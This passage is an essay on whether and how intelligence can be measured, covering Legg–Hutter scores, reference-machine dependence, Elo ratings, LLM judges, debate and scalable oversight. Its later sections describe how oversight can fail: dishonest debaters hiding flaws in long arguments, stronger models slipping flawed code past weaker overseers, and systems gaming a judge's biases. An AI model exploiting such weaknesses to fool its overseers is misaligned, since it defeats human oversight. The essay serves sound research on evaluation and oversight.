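V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in environment μ. No environment may give more than 1 in total, so V lies between 0 and 1. E contains every environment that a computer program could simulate, including those that involve chance. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Every extra bit halves the weight, so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe counts 1,024 times as much as one that takes 20.

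There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight because they want to reward agents that prefer simple explanations. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, but the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers, followed by 58. IQ test designers count 10 as correct, which shows that they expect an intelligent person to choose the simpler rule.

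An environment's weight depends on how complex it is, not on how hard it is to do well there. For example, an extremely complex environment is easy if it gives the full reward whatever the agent does.

Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, gets a very low score because it does well in one fairly complicated environment and badly almost everywhere else. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have brought reward scores higher. The highest possible score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier. AIXI considers every computable environment that fits what it has seen, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI, or calculate any agent's exact score, since K is uncomputable.

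Legg and Hutter don't regard this as a fault in the definition. They draw a comparison with randomness. If "random" meant "passes this list of tests", someone could build a patterned sequence that passed them all. They would rather define the concept as cleanly as possible and accept that testers can only estimate it. They also score an agent only on the rewards it earns, so a gigantic table of answers would get the same score as a clever algorithm that earned the same rewards. Choi's definition, by contrast, distinguishes a multiplication table from a rule for multiplying.

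Legg and Hutter argue that the measure is free of human bias by contrasting it with ordinary intelligence tests. The people who write such tests choose the puzzles and decide how much each kind counts, and these choices reflect their culture and values. The formula includes every computable problem and uses complexity to set the weights. All the models of computation proposed so far have turned out to be equally powerful, so Legg and Hutter think computation is a fundamental notion that doesn't belong to any one culture or species. But they add that "we have not entirely removed the problem".

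### The machine that sets the weights

The measure still depends on the choice of reference machine, the computer used to measure program length. Any universal computer can compute whatever another can, but a task that needs a short program on one may need a longer program on another.

Suppose environment A takes 2 bits to describe on one machine and environment B takes 5, and that these lengths are swapped on a second machine. Two bits give a weight of 1/4 and five bits a weight of 1/32. Agent X earns 0.9 in A and 0.2 in B, so its score on the first machine is 0.9/4 + 0.2/32, or about 0.231. The table gives the other scores.

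| Agent | Reward in A | Reward in B | Score, first machine | Score, second machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.231 | 0.078 |
| Y | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.106 | 0.259 |

X is more than twice as intelligent as Y on the first machine, and Y more than three times as intelligent as X on the second. Neither agent has changed, and neither have their rewards. (The full score would include infinitely many other environments, but short programs carry most of the weight.)

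Legg and Hutter knew that a new machine could reorder agents, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the machines were simple. A new machine can change any complexity by at most a fixed number of bits, and so can change any weight by at most a fixed factor. This limit offers some protection, but a factor of 8, from three bits, was enough to reverse the ranking of X and Y. Twenty bits would allow a factor of about a million, which offers very little protection for scores between 0 and 1.

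### How to make the best agent fail

Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that an agent's score can depend heavily on the choice of reference machine. They proved that for any version of AIXI there is a reference machine on which it scores close to 0 while other agents score close to 1.

The proof relies on the fact that AIXI must take some first action. Suppose that action is pressing the left button. In one possible environment, pressing left means no reward ever again, while pressing anything else brings the full reward. We can choose a reference machine that gives this environment 99% of the total weight and shares the other 1% among all the rest. AIXI then scores at most 0.01, while any agent that starts by pressing the right button scores at least 0.99.

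A separate result shows that, with a different machine, any computable agent can score very close to the maximum, even one that does nothing. The result relies on an environment that behaves like the usual weighted mixture of all environments as long as an agent follows the same rule as the chosen agent, but gives no further reward once the rule is broken. Leike and Hutter call this permanent loss of reward "hell", and they call weights that favour such an environment a "dogmatic prior".

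If an agent using these weights is about 99% sure that it is in the dogmatic environment, its expected reward for breaking the rule is at most about 0.01, because it has only a 1% chance of escaping punishment. So it should obey whenever it expects more than that from obeying. Obeying also gives it no evidence about whether the punishment is real, since both possibilities look the same until it breaks the rule. The best agent on this machine therefore follows the rule nearly all the time, and an agent that does nothing but follow the rule performs almost as well.

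AIXI can therefore be stupid by ordinary standards. If someone gives it a dogmatic prior for a terrible rule and scores it with the usual reference machine, its score can be arbitrarily close to the minimum. Leike and Hutter conclude that Legg–Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective", though I would put it less strongly.

The proofs show that perverse machines exist, but they don't settle whether two sensible machines would give very different results. Anyone who relies on sensible machines still has to say what makes a machine sensible.

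### Why a predictor recovers and an agent may not

Changing the machine matters little in compression. If translating between two machines takes 1,000 bits, no file needs more than 1,000 extra bits, which is 0.0001% of a billion-bit file.

The choice of reference machine also does little harm in prediction. The mathematician Ray Solomonoff devised a method that weights every possible program by its simplicity and discards those that have predicted wrongly. On any fixed sequence that a program can print, the number of mistakes is at most a constant multiple of the sequence's complexity, so a different machine adds only a limited number of mistakes. The predictor can recover from a bad start because it receives the next item whether or not its guess was right.

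An agent sees only the results of what it does. Suppose one door leads to a small reward and another to a large one, but the agent starts out almost certain that the second door leads to disaster. It will always open the first door and never find out that it was wrong about the second. AIXI learns to predict the value of the actions it takes, but generally not the value of those it avoids. Leike and Hutter give the example of an agent that earns a reward for each bit it predicts correctly. With a dogmatic prior, which makes it almost certain that departing from a given rule will be punished, AIXI can get stuck with a rule that is right a third of the time, when tossing a coin would be right half the time. If it maximized only the next reward, later punishment would not affect its choices and it would predict well.

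Some mistakes are also permanent. An agent that pressed the wrong button first gets no second chance, however much it learns from the experience.

Making agents explore more helps with the first of these problems. Leike and Hutter describe an agent with an extra exploration component that approaches the best possible performance, averaged over time, in every computable environment, whichever machine is chosen. However, it must take actions that, by its own estimates, are very likely to be damaging or dangerous. Exploration also improves only the agent's beliefs. The person scoring the agent still has to choose a machine, which sets the weight given to each environment, and nothing the agent learns can change those weights.

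### Attempts to repair the measure

Ranking agents across all computable environments requires some way of deciding which environments count for more. Without such weights, one could call an agent more intelligent than another only if it did at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter prove that no agent beats another in this sense, because wherever two agents act differently, some environment rewards one agent's choice and punishes the other's.

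Another idea is to allow only "natural" reference machines. Markus Müller tried to find them by asking how easily machines can simulate one another and looking for a stable distribution over all machines. No such distribution exists, as Leike and Hutter reported in 2015. One could instead require short translation programs to and from an accepted machine, but then one has to choose the accepted machine. Short translations don't exclude dogmatic machines either. In the example with a 1% chance of escaping punishment, the dogmatic machine needs only seven extra bits to run any ordinary program. The translation in the other direction has to describe the rule, but the rule "do nothing" is short.

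A practical test can partly avoid this problem by asking questions whose simplest answer is likely to be the same on all reasonable machines. The C-Test, which José Hernández-Orallo developed in the late 1990s, asks people to continue sequences such as a, d, g, j. Each question has one answer that is much simpler than the alternatives (here, m), so a modest change of machine shouldn't make a different answer the simplest. Legg and Hutter's main criticism is that test-takers only look at patterns and never have to act.

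Alexander (2019), in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, also objects to the formula because environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less determine nearly the whole score, although almost all environments are more complex than that. He replaces the score with an election in which each environment votes for whichever of two agents earns more reward there. The margin doesn't count, because multiplying all the rewards in an environment by 10,000 leaves the problem the same. In the example, environment A votes for agent X and environment B votes for agent Y.

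If finitely many environments vote on which agent is more intelligent, Arrow's impossibility theorem implies that any voting rule meeting two reasonable conditions makes one environment a dictator. That environment alone would be a poor measure of intelligence, because for any agent there is another that ignores everything it observes, repeats the first agent's moves in that environment, and earns the same reward. With infinitely many environments, rules without a dictator do exist. Each corresponds to an "ultrafilter", a list of the groups of environments that are large enough to win. For any group, the list contains either that group or the group of all environments outside it, and if the list contains two groups, it also contains their overlap.

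These rules are less democratic than they sound. If we split the environments by whether their first observation is an even or an odd number, one of the two groups is on the list and decides every election by itself. Which group it is depends on the ultrafilter, and logicians have proved that nobody can write down a concrete example of an ultrafilter without a dictator.

Alexander acknowledges that his approach doesn't remove the choice. Different electorates can rank the same two agents differently, which he counts in favour of his approach because they might measure different types of intelligence. He thinks a definition that can't avoid arbitrary choices should state them as a parameter instead of hiding them. One such choice is how much risk to accept. If environments can punish as well as reward, one agent might stop once it has earned 1 point while another plays on. Which one we judge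 more intelligent depends on whether we prefer a safe point or the chance of a higher total.

Bennett (2024), in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, thinks the problem starts with the idea of intelligent software. What a program does depends on the hardware that interprets it, so a claim about the program alone is incomplete. He compares separating software from hardware to Descartes's separation of mind from body, and proposes describing an agent as part of its environment. He then defines intelligence as the ability to generalise from few examples. He argues that the best way to do this is to choose the "weakest" rule that fits the examples, the one that rules out least. For instance, suppose a new employee sees everyone leave wet umbrellas at the door. "No wet umbrellas inside" and "no umbrellas or bags inside" might both fit what she has seen, but the first is weaker.

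In *Is Complexity an Illusion?*, another paper from the same year, Bennett argues that how simple something is depends entirely on the vocabulary used to describe it. If the vocabulary had a separate word for every possible fact, any behaviour could be described in one word, so all behaviours would be equally simple. He also reports experiments in which choosing weak rules over simple ones improved the rate of generalisation by 110% to 500%.

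This explains well why complexity can't supply neutral weights. But Bennett's upper limit on intelligence, which he calls objective, assumes that all tasks are equally likely. He argues that any other assumption would mean that the environment favours some goals over others. Equal weights, however, also depend on how we count tasks. If we count two similar tasks as one, every other task gets slightly more weight. Bennett also says that no real system can reach the limit, because real systems have finite vocabularies. Any comparison of real systems would therefore again depend on a particular vocabulary.

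### Does "relative" mean "arbitrary"?

None of these repairs removes the choice, but the results about reference machines don't show that intelligence exists only relative to our expectations, because the scores don't depend on what anyone expects. Once someone has named the first machine, X scores 0.231 and Y scores 0.106 even if everyone expected the opposite. If people got used to X and stopped being impressed, it would still score 0.9 in A. Expectations do plausibly explain when people are impressed, since we may call something intelligent when it does better than we thought such a thing could. Minsky's remark about performances that we respect but do not understand comes close to this view.

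Hughes and colleagues say that open-endedness is objective once the observer is fixed. A Legg–Hutter score is likewise objective once the machine is fixed, although nobody can calculate it exactly. Hughes and colleagues also suggest that reasonable observers may converge. If a reasonable observer is one whose predictions eventually come close to those of Solomonoff's method, all reasonable observers would eventually agree on which systems are open-ended.

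It is reasonable to hope that observers will eventually agree about open-endedness, because the observer in that definition only watches and predicts, and a predictor can recover from a bad start. There is no similar reason to expect agreement about the intelligence of agents. Even predictors may take a very long time to agree, and real observers have limits that Solomonoff's method doesn't. Ben, who could look back over only 100 digits, would never agree with Anna about the repeating string.

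Velocity is a helpful comparison because it is relative but not a matter of opinion. If a passenger walks forwards at 5 km/h through a train travelling at 100 km/h, her velocity is 5 km/h relative to the train and 105 km/h relative to the track. It makes no sense to ask for her velocity relative to nothing, but anyone who knows the train's speed can convert either of these two figures into the other.

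Even a ranking can depend on the frame of reference. If one car travels at 50 km/h and another at 30 km/h in the same direction, the first is faster relative to the road. Relative to a lorry keeping pace with the first car, the second is faster, because it moves backwards at 20 km/h while the first stands still. But the gap between the cars changes by 20 km each hour in every frame. Similarly, the rewards of X and Y are the same whichever machine sets the weights.

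The comparison with velocity isn't perfect. Converting a velocity requires only the velocity of the new frame, whereas converting a Legg–Hutter score requires the agent's reward in every environment, because each environment's weight may change by a different amount. There is also an obvious reason for traffic laws to measure speed relative to the road, but no equally obvious reason to choose a particular reference machine. A relative measure need not be arbitrary, but the choice of frame has to be justified. A machine built around AIXI's first move is arbitrary because its designer chose it to get a particular result.

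Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, doubt that anyone can justify a single scale of intelligence. They define intelligence much as Legg and Hutter do, as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, but they think there are too many kinds of goal and environment and no principled way to weigh them against each other. They write that one model might put a system's intelligence at 3.56, but there will always be another model, about as plausible, that gives a very different figure. Leike and Hutter's proofs support this view, at least for a scale that covers every computable environment.

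Some rankings do not depend on the choice of machine. If an agent Z earned 0.95 in A and 1.0 in B, it would outrank both X and Y on either machine. This works only for a limited list of environments, but people who want a system for a particular purpose usually have such a list. A single scale can also be useful when abilities tend to go together, as they do in human intelligence tests, because different weights then produce similar rankings. Chilson and Schwitzgebel say that a single number loses a lot of information to the extent that these correlations are weak. Researchers have to measure how weak they are in AI systems.

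### The human standard, and whether it moves

There is a fairly good case for choosing human observers as the frame of reference. Hughes and colleagues allow any observer in their definition, partly so that it can cover biological evolution and systems that surpass us. But they call humans the "pre-eminent" observers for AI research, because its aim is to produce things that are valuable to people. They also give a safety reason. If a superhuman system judged its own output, we could not tell from its judgement that people could no longer follow that output.

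Chilson and Schwitzgebel object to using humans as the standard for general intelligence. Apes presumably have general intelligence although they are bad at spelling, and humans can't sense electrical fields in water or work out a hundred digits of pi in their heads. They prefer to call human intelligence "familiar" and AI "strange", which makes clear that the comparison is with us. They add that one should also say who "us" is, since a hunter-gatherer's intelligence may seem less familiar to a Western student than a neighbour's.

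These two positions are compatible. Human observers are the right choice for testing whether people can understand, use or oversee a system, just as the road is the right frame of reference for a speed limit. That doesn't make them the measure of intelligence in general. They also don't share a single frame of reference, since the trained writers and general readers reached opposite verdicts on the same chatbots.

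The human standard also seems to change whenever a machine meets it. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* makes this charge in its title. People regarded chess, the usual example, as a pinnacle of human intellect until computers mastered it. The same had happened earlier with memory and arithmetic. The computer scientist John McCarthy reputedly said, "As soon as it works, no one calls it AI anymore." Changing the standard would be fine if intelligence were relative to our expectations, because a machine would then stop being intelligent once we expected it to succeed.

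On any other view, it matters why the judge changed the standard. Sometimes people learn that a test was poor evidence. Those who use IQ tests assume that the person being tested isn't just a collection of tricks for answering IQ questions. That is safe to assume about people, but Legg and Hutter point out that it may be false of a computer, and they cite a 2003 program that could get a respectable score. Anyone who then stops trusting IQ tests for machines has learned something about the tests and still means the same thing by "intelligent".

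In other cases, judges hold errors against a machine that they would excuse in a person. Image classifiers sometimes make ridiculous mistakes, such as confusing a strawberry with a toy poodle, and critics have taken these to show that the programs understand nothing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reply that nobody treats optical illusions as proof that humans lack general intelligence. By the same reasoning, they argue, enthusiasts can't infer broad ability from a high score on one kind of test.

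Judges can guard against moving the standard by writing it down before they see the results. A formula makes this easier, even if it depends on a reference machine. Legg and Hutter's formula would have given Deep Blue the same low score before and after it beat the world chess champion, as long as nobody changed the reference machine.

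## Can a weaker judge measure a stronger system?

Writing a standard down in advance stops a judge from changing it, but the judge still has to recognise whether a system meets it. Some people doubt that a judge can do this for a system more capable than the judge. Zhao, a researcher at Tencent, calls this the "Observer Constraint Hypothesis" and suggests that an observer may need to be able to represent more than a system can in order to evaluate that system's thinking reliably.

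The geometric argument is that people can keep track of only a few dimensions at once, while a language model's behaviour may depend on structures with many more. Anyone trying to understand that behaviour has to reduce it to fewer dimensions, which loses some information. Similarly, an upright cylinder under an overhead lamp can cast the same round shadow as a ball, so the shadow alone is not enough to tell them apart.

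Zhao also had three leading language models sort 100 artificial dialogues by level of thinking, and all three agreed on 87% of them. As Zhao acknowledges, this doesn't test the hypothesis. There were no human judges to compare with the models, and the models may have agreed because their training gave them the same biases. The geometric argument is also weaker than it looks, because a judge doesn't need to understand a whole system to measure one thing about it. A surveyor, for example, can work out the height of a tower from its shadow and the angle of the sun, without knowing anything about the rooms inside.

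*Inferential Proximity and Efficient Evaluation of Intelligence* (2026) makes the milder claim that an evaluation is reliable to the extent that the judge and the system sense and interpret the world in similar ways. On this view, a system is hard to evaluate when it is very different from the judge, and it could be very different without being stronger. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2013), in *On the universality of cognitive tests*, give the example of Kate Allatt, who had locked-in syndrome. People assumed that she was in a vegetative state until they realised she could spell out words by blinking. They could find this out without being cleverer than she was, as long as they watched her eyes.

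Dowe and Hernández-Orallo want tests that set every subject the same task and change only the interface, such as how the subject answers. In an early trial of one such test, humans didn't clearly beat some simple AI programs. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo concluded that the prototype didn't measure intelligence properly. That was reasonable, since its patterns were simple and it left out social behaviour, but they also knew beforehand that humans ought to win, and nobody has that kind of knowledge about a system stronger than everyone.

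### Letting the result decide

In games, a judge can ignore how the players think and look at who won. In the second game of AlphaGo's 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol, the program's move 37 put a stone on the fifth line from the edge, where experts rarely play at that stage. One English-language commentator called it a very strange move, and the other said he had thought it was a mistake. AlphaGo estimated the chance of a human playing it at about one in 10,000, a prediction loss of about 13.3 bits. AlphaGo won the game, and the match by four games to one.

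Anyone who knows the rules of Go can confirm that result, even if move 37 would have baffled them as much as it did the commentators. But the win is evidence about the program, not the move, since AlphaGo might have won with a more ordinary one. Five games are also too few to be sure about the program. If two players were equally good, a given one would still win at least four of the five games about 19% of the time.

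Over many games, Elo ratings combine the results into a single scale. The physicist Arpad Elo devised them for chess. If one player's rating is d points above another's, the formula predicts that the stronger player will score, on average,

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

points per game, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. A lead of 200 points gives 0.76, and a lead of 400 gives 0.91. After each game, both ratings move in proportion to how far the result differed from the prediction, so an underdog gains more from a win than a favourite does.

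The formula requires no knowledge of the game, and it can rank players who are far stronger than any human. In *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017), David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind rated AlphaGo Zero at 5,185 and an earlier version, AlphaGo Master, at 4,858. The 327-point gap implies that Zero would win about 87% of their games, and it won 89 out of 100.

Elo ratings describe a player only relative to its opponents, so adding 1,000 points to everyone's rating would not change any predicted result. A player can also have a high rating despite a weakness that its usual opponents don't exploit. For example, amateurs can learn strategies that beat superhuman Go programs.

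Researchers can also use outcomes to judge some kinds of research. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measures how well AI models design experiments and draw conclusions from them. Each model works on eight open-ended problems in AI research, and a separate program writes the code so that the model's coding skill doesn't affect its score. The score depends on how much computing a model needs to match the best human expert on a problem, so no judge has to decide whether its choice of experiments is sensible. A model that needs half as much computing as another has twice the "taste". The best of the 20 models, Opus 5.5, scored 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37.

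Someone still has to choose which outcome to measure. By the computing measure, the leading models' scores have doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. Using the quality of the models' final results instead, Sherburn finds a doubling every 14.6 months and no change of pace. The outcomes must also be recorded correctly, and the answer keys for written tests are sometimes wrong.

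### Averaging many poor verdicts

Wilhelm Steinitz, the first world chess champion, died 75 years before Vladimir Kramnik was born, so they never played a game that could show who was better. In *Computer Analysis of World Chess Champions* (2006), Matej Guid and Ivan Bratko used a chess program, Crafty, to evaluate the moves of 14 champions in title matches and compare the players.

Crafty searched 12 half-moves ahead and compared each move a champion played with its own top choice. If it rated its own move at an advantage of 0.40 pawns and the champion's at 0.25, the champion's loss on that move was 0.15 pawns. Guid and Bratko left out the opening moves, which players often know by heart, and positions that one side was already winning easily. They also estimated how difficult the positions were, because someone who plays quiet games has fewer chances to go wrong. José Raúl Capablanca, champion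 in the 1920s, had the smallest average loss.

Critics objected that Crafty was weaker than many of the champions, so when it marked a move as a mistake, the champion might have seen something it had missed. Guid, Bratko and Aritz Pérez replied in *How Trustworthy is Crafty's Analysis of World Chess Champions?* (2008). They varied how far ahead Crafty looked, in effect making the judge weaker or stronger, and concluded that two champions whose scores differed significantly were unlikely to swap places in the ranking. In 2011 Guid and Bratko compared the rankings produced by several programs, including Rybka 3, which was much stronger than Crafty, and found them broadly similar.

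They also gave a simple mathematical reason why a weak judge can rank strong players. Suppose every position offers two moves, one of them better. Player A finds the better move 90% of the time and player B 80%, while the judge finds it only 70% of the time. The judge agrees with A when both are right or both are wrong. If their mistakes are unrelated, that happens in 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 66% of positions. The figure for B is 62%. The judge's scores are far below both players' true accuracy, but they still rank A above B.

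A weak judge needs more evidence. In this judge's scores, the real gap of ten percentage points between A and B shrinks to four. To separate the players by two standard deviations, this judge would need about 1,150 positions from each, while a perfect judge would need about 100.

The same approach works for comparing two AI systems. Suppose a judge sees pairs of answers, one from each system, and prefers the better system's answer 60% of the time. Over 400 comparisons, the better system should win about 240. A judge who tossed a coin would give it 200 on average, with a standard deviation of √(400 × ½ × ½) = 10. A total of 240 is four standard deviations above that average, which would almost never happen by luck. After 20 comparisons, the better system would lead by about 12 to 8, which often happens by luck.

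This arithmetic depends on the mistakes being unrelated. If the judge likes long answers and the worse system pads everything, the judge might prefer the better system only 40% of the time. The better system would then win about 160 of 400 comparisons, which is also four standard deviations from chance, but in the wrong direction. More comparisons would make the judge more confident in the wrong ranking.

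Even slightly correlated errors can remove most of the benefit of averaging. If the correlation between any two of the 400 verdicts is 0.05, together they carry as much information as about 19 independent ones. The better system's expected lead is then less than one standard deviation. Crafty's ranking is open to a similar doubt, because Capablanca may simply have played more like a computer than the other champions did. Rybka's agreement is weaker support than it may seem, because chess programs of that period had a lot in common.

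Language models make such overlaps a practical problem, because developers often use one model to grade another. Shashwat Goel and colleagues measured them in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025). Two good models will often agree simply because both are right, so the measure counts only agreement beyond what their accuracy would predict:

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

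Suppose two models answer yes-or-no questions and each is right 90% of the time. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would agree on 0.81 + 0.01 = 82% of the questions. If they agree on 94% instead, the measure is (0.94 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about 0.67. The full version also uses the probabilities that the models give to their answers. Goel and colleagues found that judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after controlling for those models' accuracy, and that more capable models tend to make more similar mistakes.

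A judge's own mistakes can greatly distort the score it gives a system. Suppose a judge marks a system's yes-or-no answers by comparing them with its own, and both are right 80% of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, the answers match when both are right (64%) or both are wrong (4%), so the judge gives the system 68% instead of its true score of 80%. If they make exactly the same mistakes, their answers always match and the judge gives the system 100%.

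One remedy is to have human experts mark a sample of the answers, estimate the judge's error from that sample, and correct its verdicts on the rest. *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Florian Dorner, Vivian Nastl and Moritz Hardt, 2024) shows that if the judge is no more accurate than the system, no correction of this kind can cut the number of answers experts must mark by more than half, however many verdicts the judge gives. The savings in the paper's experiments were smaller still.

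Let ρ be the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the experts'. With unlimited free verdicts from the judge, the best correction reduces the number of expert labels needed by a fraction ρ². In the example with unrelated mistakes, ρ is about 0.51 and ρ² about 0.26, so a team that needed 1,000 expert labels would now need about 735. If the judge and the system make identical mistakes, the judge marks everything correct and saves the team nothing. A weak judge can therefore save a little of the experts' time, but the team still needs a lot of it.

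### Checking an answer one could not have found

Sometimes a judge can verify a single answer without averaging. The accountant who watched the mental calculator might have taken a while to find the factors of 9,991, but could confirm in seconds that 97 times 103 equals 9,991. The factors are a certificate, evidence that is easy to check even if it was very hard to find.

Many problems have certificates for one answer but no known certificates for the opposite one. If a system claims that a van can visit 200 towns in under 5,000 km, it can list the towns in order and the judge can add up the distances. If it claims that no such route exists, it has no obvious list to show. Most computer scientists expect that solving is sometimes fundamentally harder than checking in this sense, but no one has proved it. This open question is the P versus NP problem.

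A judge who can ask questions can check more than one who only reads. Suppose someone who can't tell red from green holds two balls that look identical to him, and a friend claims that they have different colours. He puts them behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, and shows them again. The friend has to say whether he swapped them. If the balls were identical, she could only guess, and her chance of being right 20 times in a row would be about one in a million. So if she keeps answering correctly, he can become practically certain that the balls differ, even though he can't see the difference.

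In an interactive proof, a weaker judge checks a claim by questioning a more powerful system. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced the idea in the 1980s. In 1990 Adi Shamir proved that a judge with a modest amount of computing time can check any claim that a computer could settle using a modest amount of memory, even if settling it would take an astronomical amount of time. For example, the judge could question the system about who wins a position in the board game Hex with perfect play. The judge has only a tiny chance of accepting a false answer, however clever the system is. A judge therefore does not always have to match the system it judges. But the theorem applies only to precisely stated claims, and the system may have to do an enormous amount of work to answer the questions.

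Mathematicians increasingly rely on proof checkers such as Lean. They write a proof in a formal language, and a fairly small program checks that every step follows from the rules. The program can do this even though it couldn't have found the proof.

A proof checker can settle doubts that expert referees cannot. In 1998 the mathematician Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which holds that no arrangement of equal balls fills space more densely than the pyramid grocers use to stack oranges. The proof combined a long written argument with extensive computer calculations. After several years, the referees reported that they were 99% certain it was correct but could not check all of it.

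Hales then led a team that rewrote the whole proof in formal languages, as they describe in *A Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (2017). They finished in 2014, and the proof checkers HOL Light and Isabelle confirmed the steps that the referees could not.

People still have to check that the formal statement matches what its author claims to have proved, as the Yang–Mills committee did. Reading a statement is usually much easier than finding its proof, but the reader has to know the subject.

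### Debates in front of a weaker judge

Most claims can't be written in Lean. For these, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in *AI safety via debate* (2018) that two AI systems argue against each other, because a judge who can't follow a long argument may still be able to follow a dispute about one step. If an argument has 1,000 steps and the debaters disagree about the conclusion, they can check whether they already disagree at the halfway point. Repeating this about ten times narrows the dispute to a single step, and the judge only has to decide that one. Some newer benchmarks use a related idea and score models on the faults they find in one another's answers.

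The early experiments gave the debaters information the judge lacked. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues had judges answer questions about stories that only the debaters could read. Human judges were right 60% of the time without a debate and 88% of the time after one. For judges that were weaker language models, accuracy rose from 48% to 76%. The debaters could quote the story, and the judges could see which quotations were genuine, so a debater could offer something like a certificate.

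Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a wider range of tasks, including mathematics, programming and logic, in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024). They compared debate with "consultancy", in which a single AI adviser argues for an answer and the judge asks questions. When the adviser's side was chosen at random, judges did better with debate on every kind of task. Judges with debate also clearly did better than judges with no help when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't, but the results on other tasks were mixed. The experiments therefore support debate as a way to pass on information, but provide much less evidence on whether it makes up for a judge's weaker reasoning. All the models were far weaker than today's.

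*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), by Joshua Engels and colleagues, examines how oversight changes as the gap in ability grows. They set up games between a weaker model acting as overseer and a stronger one trying to get something past it, and rated both sides with a version of Elo. They estimated that with a gap of 400 points in general ability, the overseer's side would succeed in about 52% of debates, but in only 10% of games where it had to spot a hidden flaw in computer code. The task therefore matters at least as much as the gap, and code is harder to oversee when nobody points out where to look.

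A dishonest debater can also exploit the method by building a long argument that contains a mistake nobody can find. An honest opponent may know the conclusion is false but be unable to identify the faulty step. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras, 2025) proposes a way round this. One AI breaks its claim into smaller claims, and the other estimates how probable each of those is, without having to identify the false one. The paper proves that an honest debater can win under these rules, but only if the argument doesn't depend on tiny differences in the probabilities. This restriction matters because many small doubts can together undermine a long chain of reasoning.

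### Proposals that nobody can check

A research proposal has no certificate that a judge could check, because its value depends on experiments that nobody has run yet, and sometimes on risks from AI systems that nobody has built. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether AI models could judge proposals for AI safety research. One proposal was to study whether a model that runs inside a monitoring system picks up information that would help to attack that system.

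The AI model Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal independently, then split into pairs, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. To test the scores, Baig and colleagues checked how often one researcher's preference between two proposals matched the preferences of the two researchers in the other pair. Before the discussions, it matched 53% of the time, hardly better than chance. After the discussions, preferences that researchers reported holding with strong confidence matched 68% of the time.

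The team then kept only pairs of proposals that one confident researcher had scored at least two points apart, and limited how often any proposal could appear. That left 92 pairs, and the team estimates that other researchers agree with the label on 77% of them. For 50 of the pairs, another researcher had scored both proposals, and agreement with the label was 83%. These were the clearest cases the team could find, so neither figure measures how well experts would agree about an ordinary pair.

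The best of the 19 models, Fable 5, matched the labels on 60% of the 92 pairs. The standard deviation for a model that guesses is about 5.2 percentage points, so 60% is barely distinguishable from luck. If all 19 models had guessed independently, the best would have reached 60% about four times in ten. There is some reason to think Fable 5 was not just lucky, because its score rose from 48% to 60% with more reasoning, and also rose with more reasoning when it scored proposals one at a time. No other model improved in both formats.

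The judge in the averaging example is right 60% of the time, and 400 of its verdicts would be enough to rank two systems if its mistakes were unrelated, but they probably aren't. Swapping the order of two proposals changed some models' preference probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Showing both orders, as Baig and colleagues did, fixes this fairly easily. The models also tended to reward proposals for answering the question that had prompted them, although the instructions told judges not to focus on that, and this habit is harder to correct. Fable 5 matched 69% of the labels when the two proposals came from different questions, and its overall score implies that it matched only about a quarter of the other 18 labels. A system that learned to echo the question would do well with such a judge, no matter how many verdicts were averaged.

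The comparison with humans isn't quite fair to the models. In the LessWrong discussion of *TASTE*, a reader pointed out that the researchers, unlike the models, had talked to one another before settling on their scores. A co-author replied that a fairer conclusion might be that models do worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion. Another reader calculated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and doubted that anyone could form a considered opinion in that time.

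Baig and colleagues point out that Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

The labels record which proposals researchers preferred, and nobody knows which would have led to better research, so these models' low scores don't by themselves show poor judgement about research. Suppose the labels pick the more valuable proposal 80% of the time. A perfect judge would then score 80%, while a judge that had learned to copy the researchers' tastes, including their mistakes, could score 90%. A low score could therefore come from a judge that knows less than the researchers or, in principle, from one that knows more and often disagrees with them. These models' sensitivity to order and to the question makes the first explanation much more likely. For a future model without such obvious faults, it would be harder to tell which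 explanation was right.

Outcomes might help to separate the two. *TastyBench* asks models to predict which papers will gather citations faster, and finds that leading models are quite bad at it. Citations don't depend on a panel's opinion, but they depend on what other researchers find fashionable or useful, and *TastyBench* says they are probably a flawed measure of quality. Sherburn found that the best model designed experiments better than experts did, but the problems came with a score to improve.

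The most direct test would be to carry out both proposals in each pair and compare the results. This is expensive, as shown by the earlier study that carried out human and AI research ideas. A judge would also have to decide which of the two finished safety projects was more useful, and if the projects concern AI systems that don't exist yet, the judge may have to wait years to find out.

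## What goes wrong when a test's authors are weaker than the system tested?

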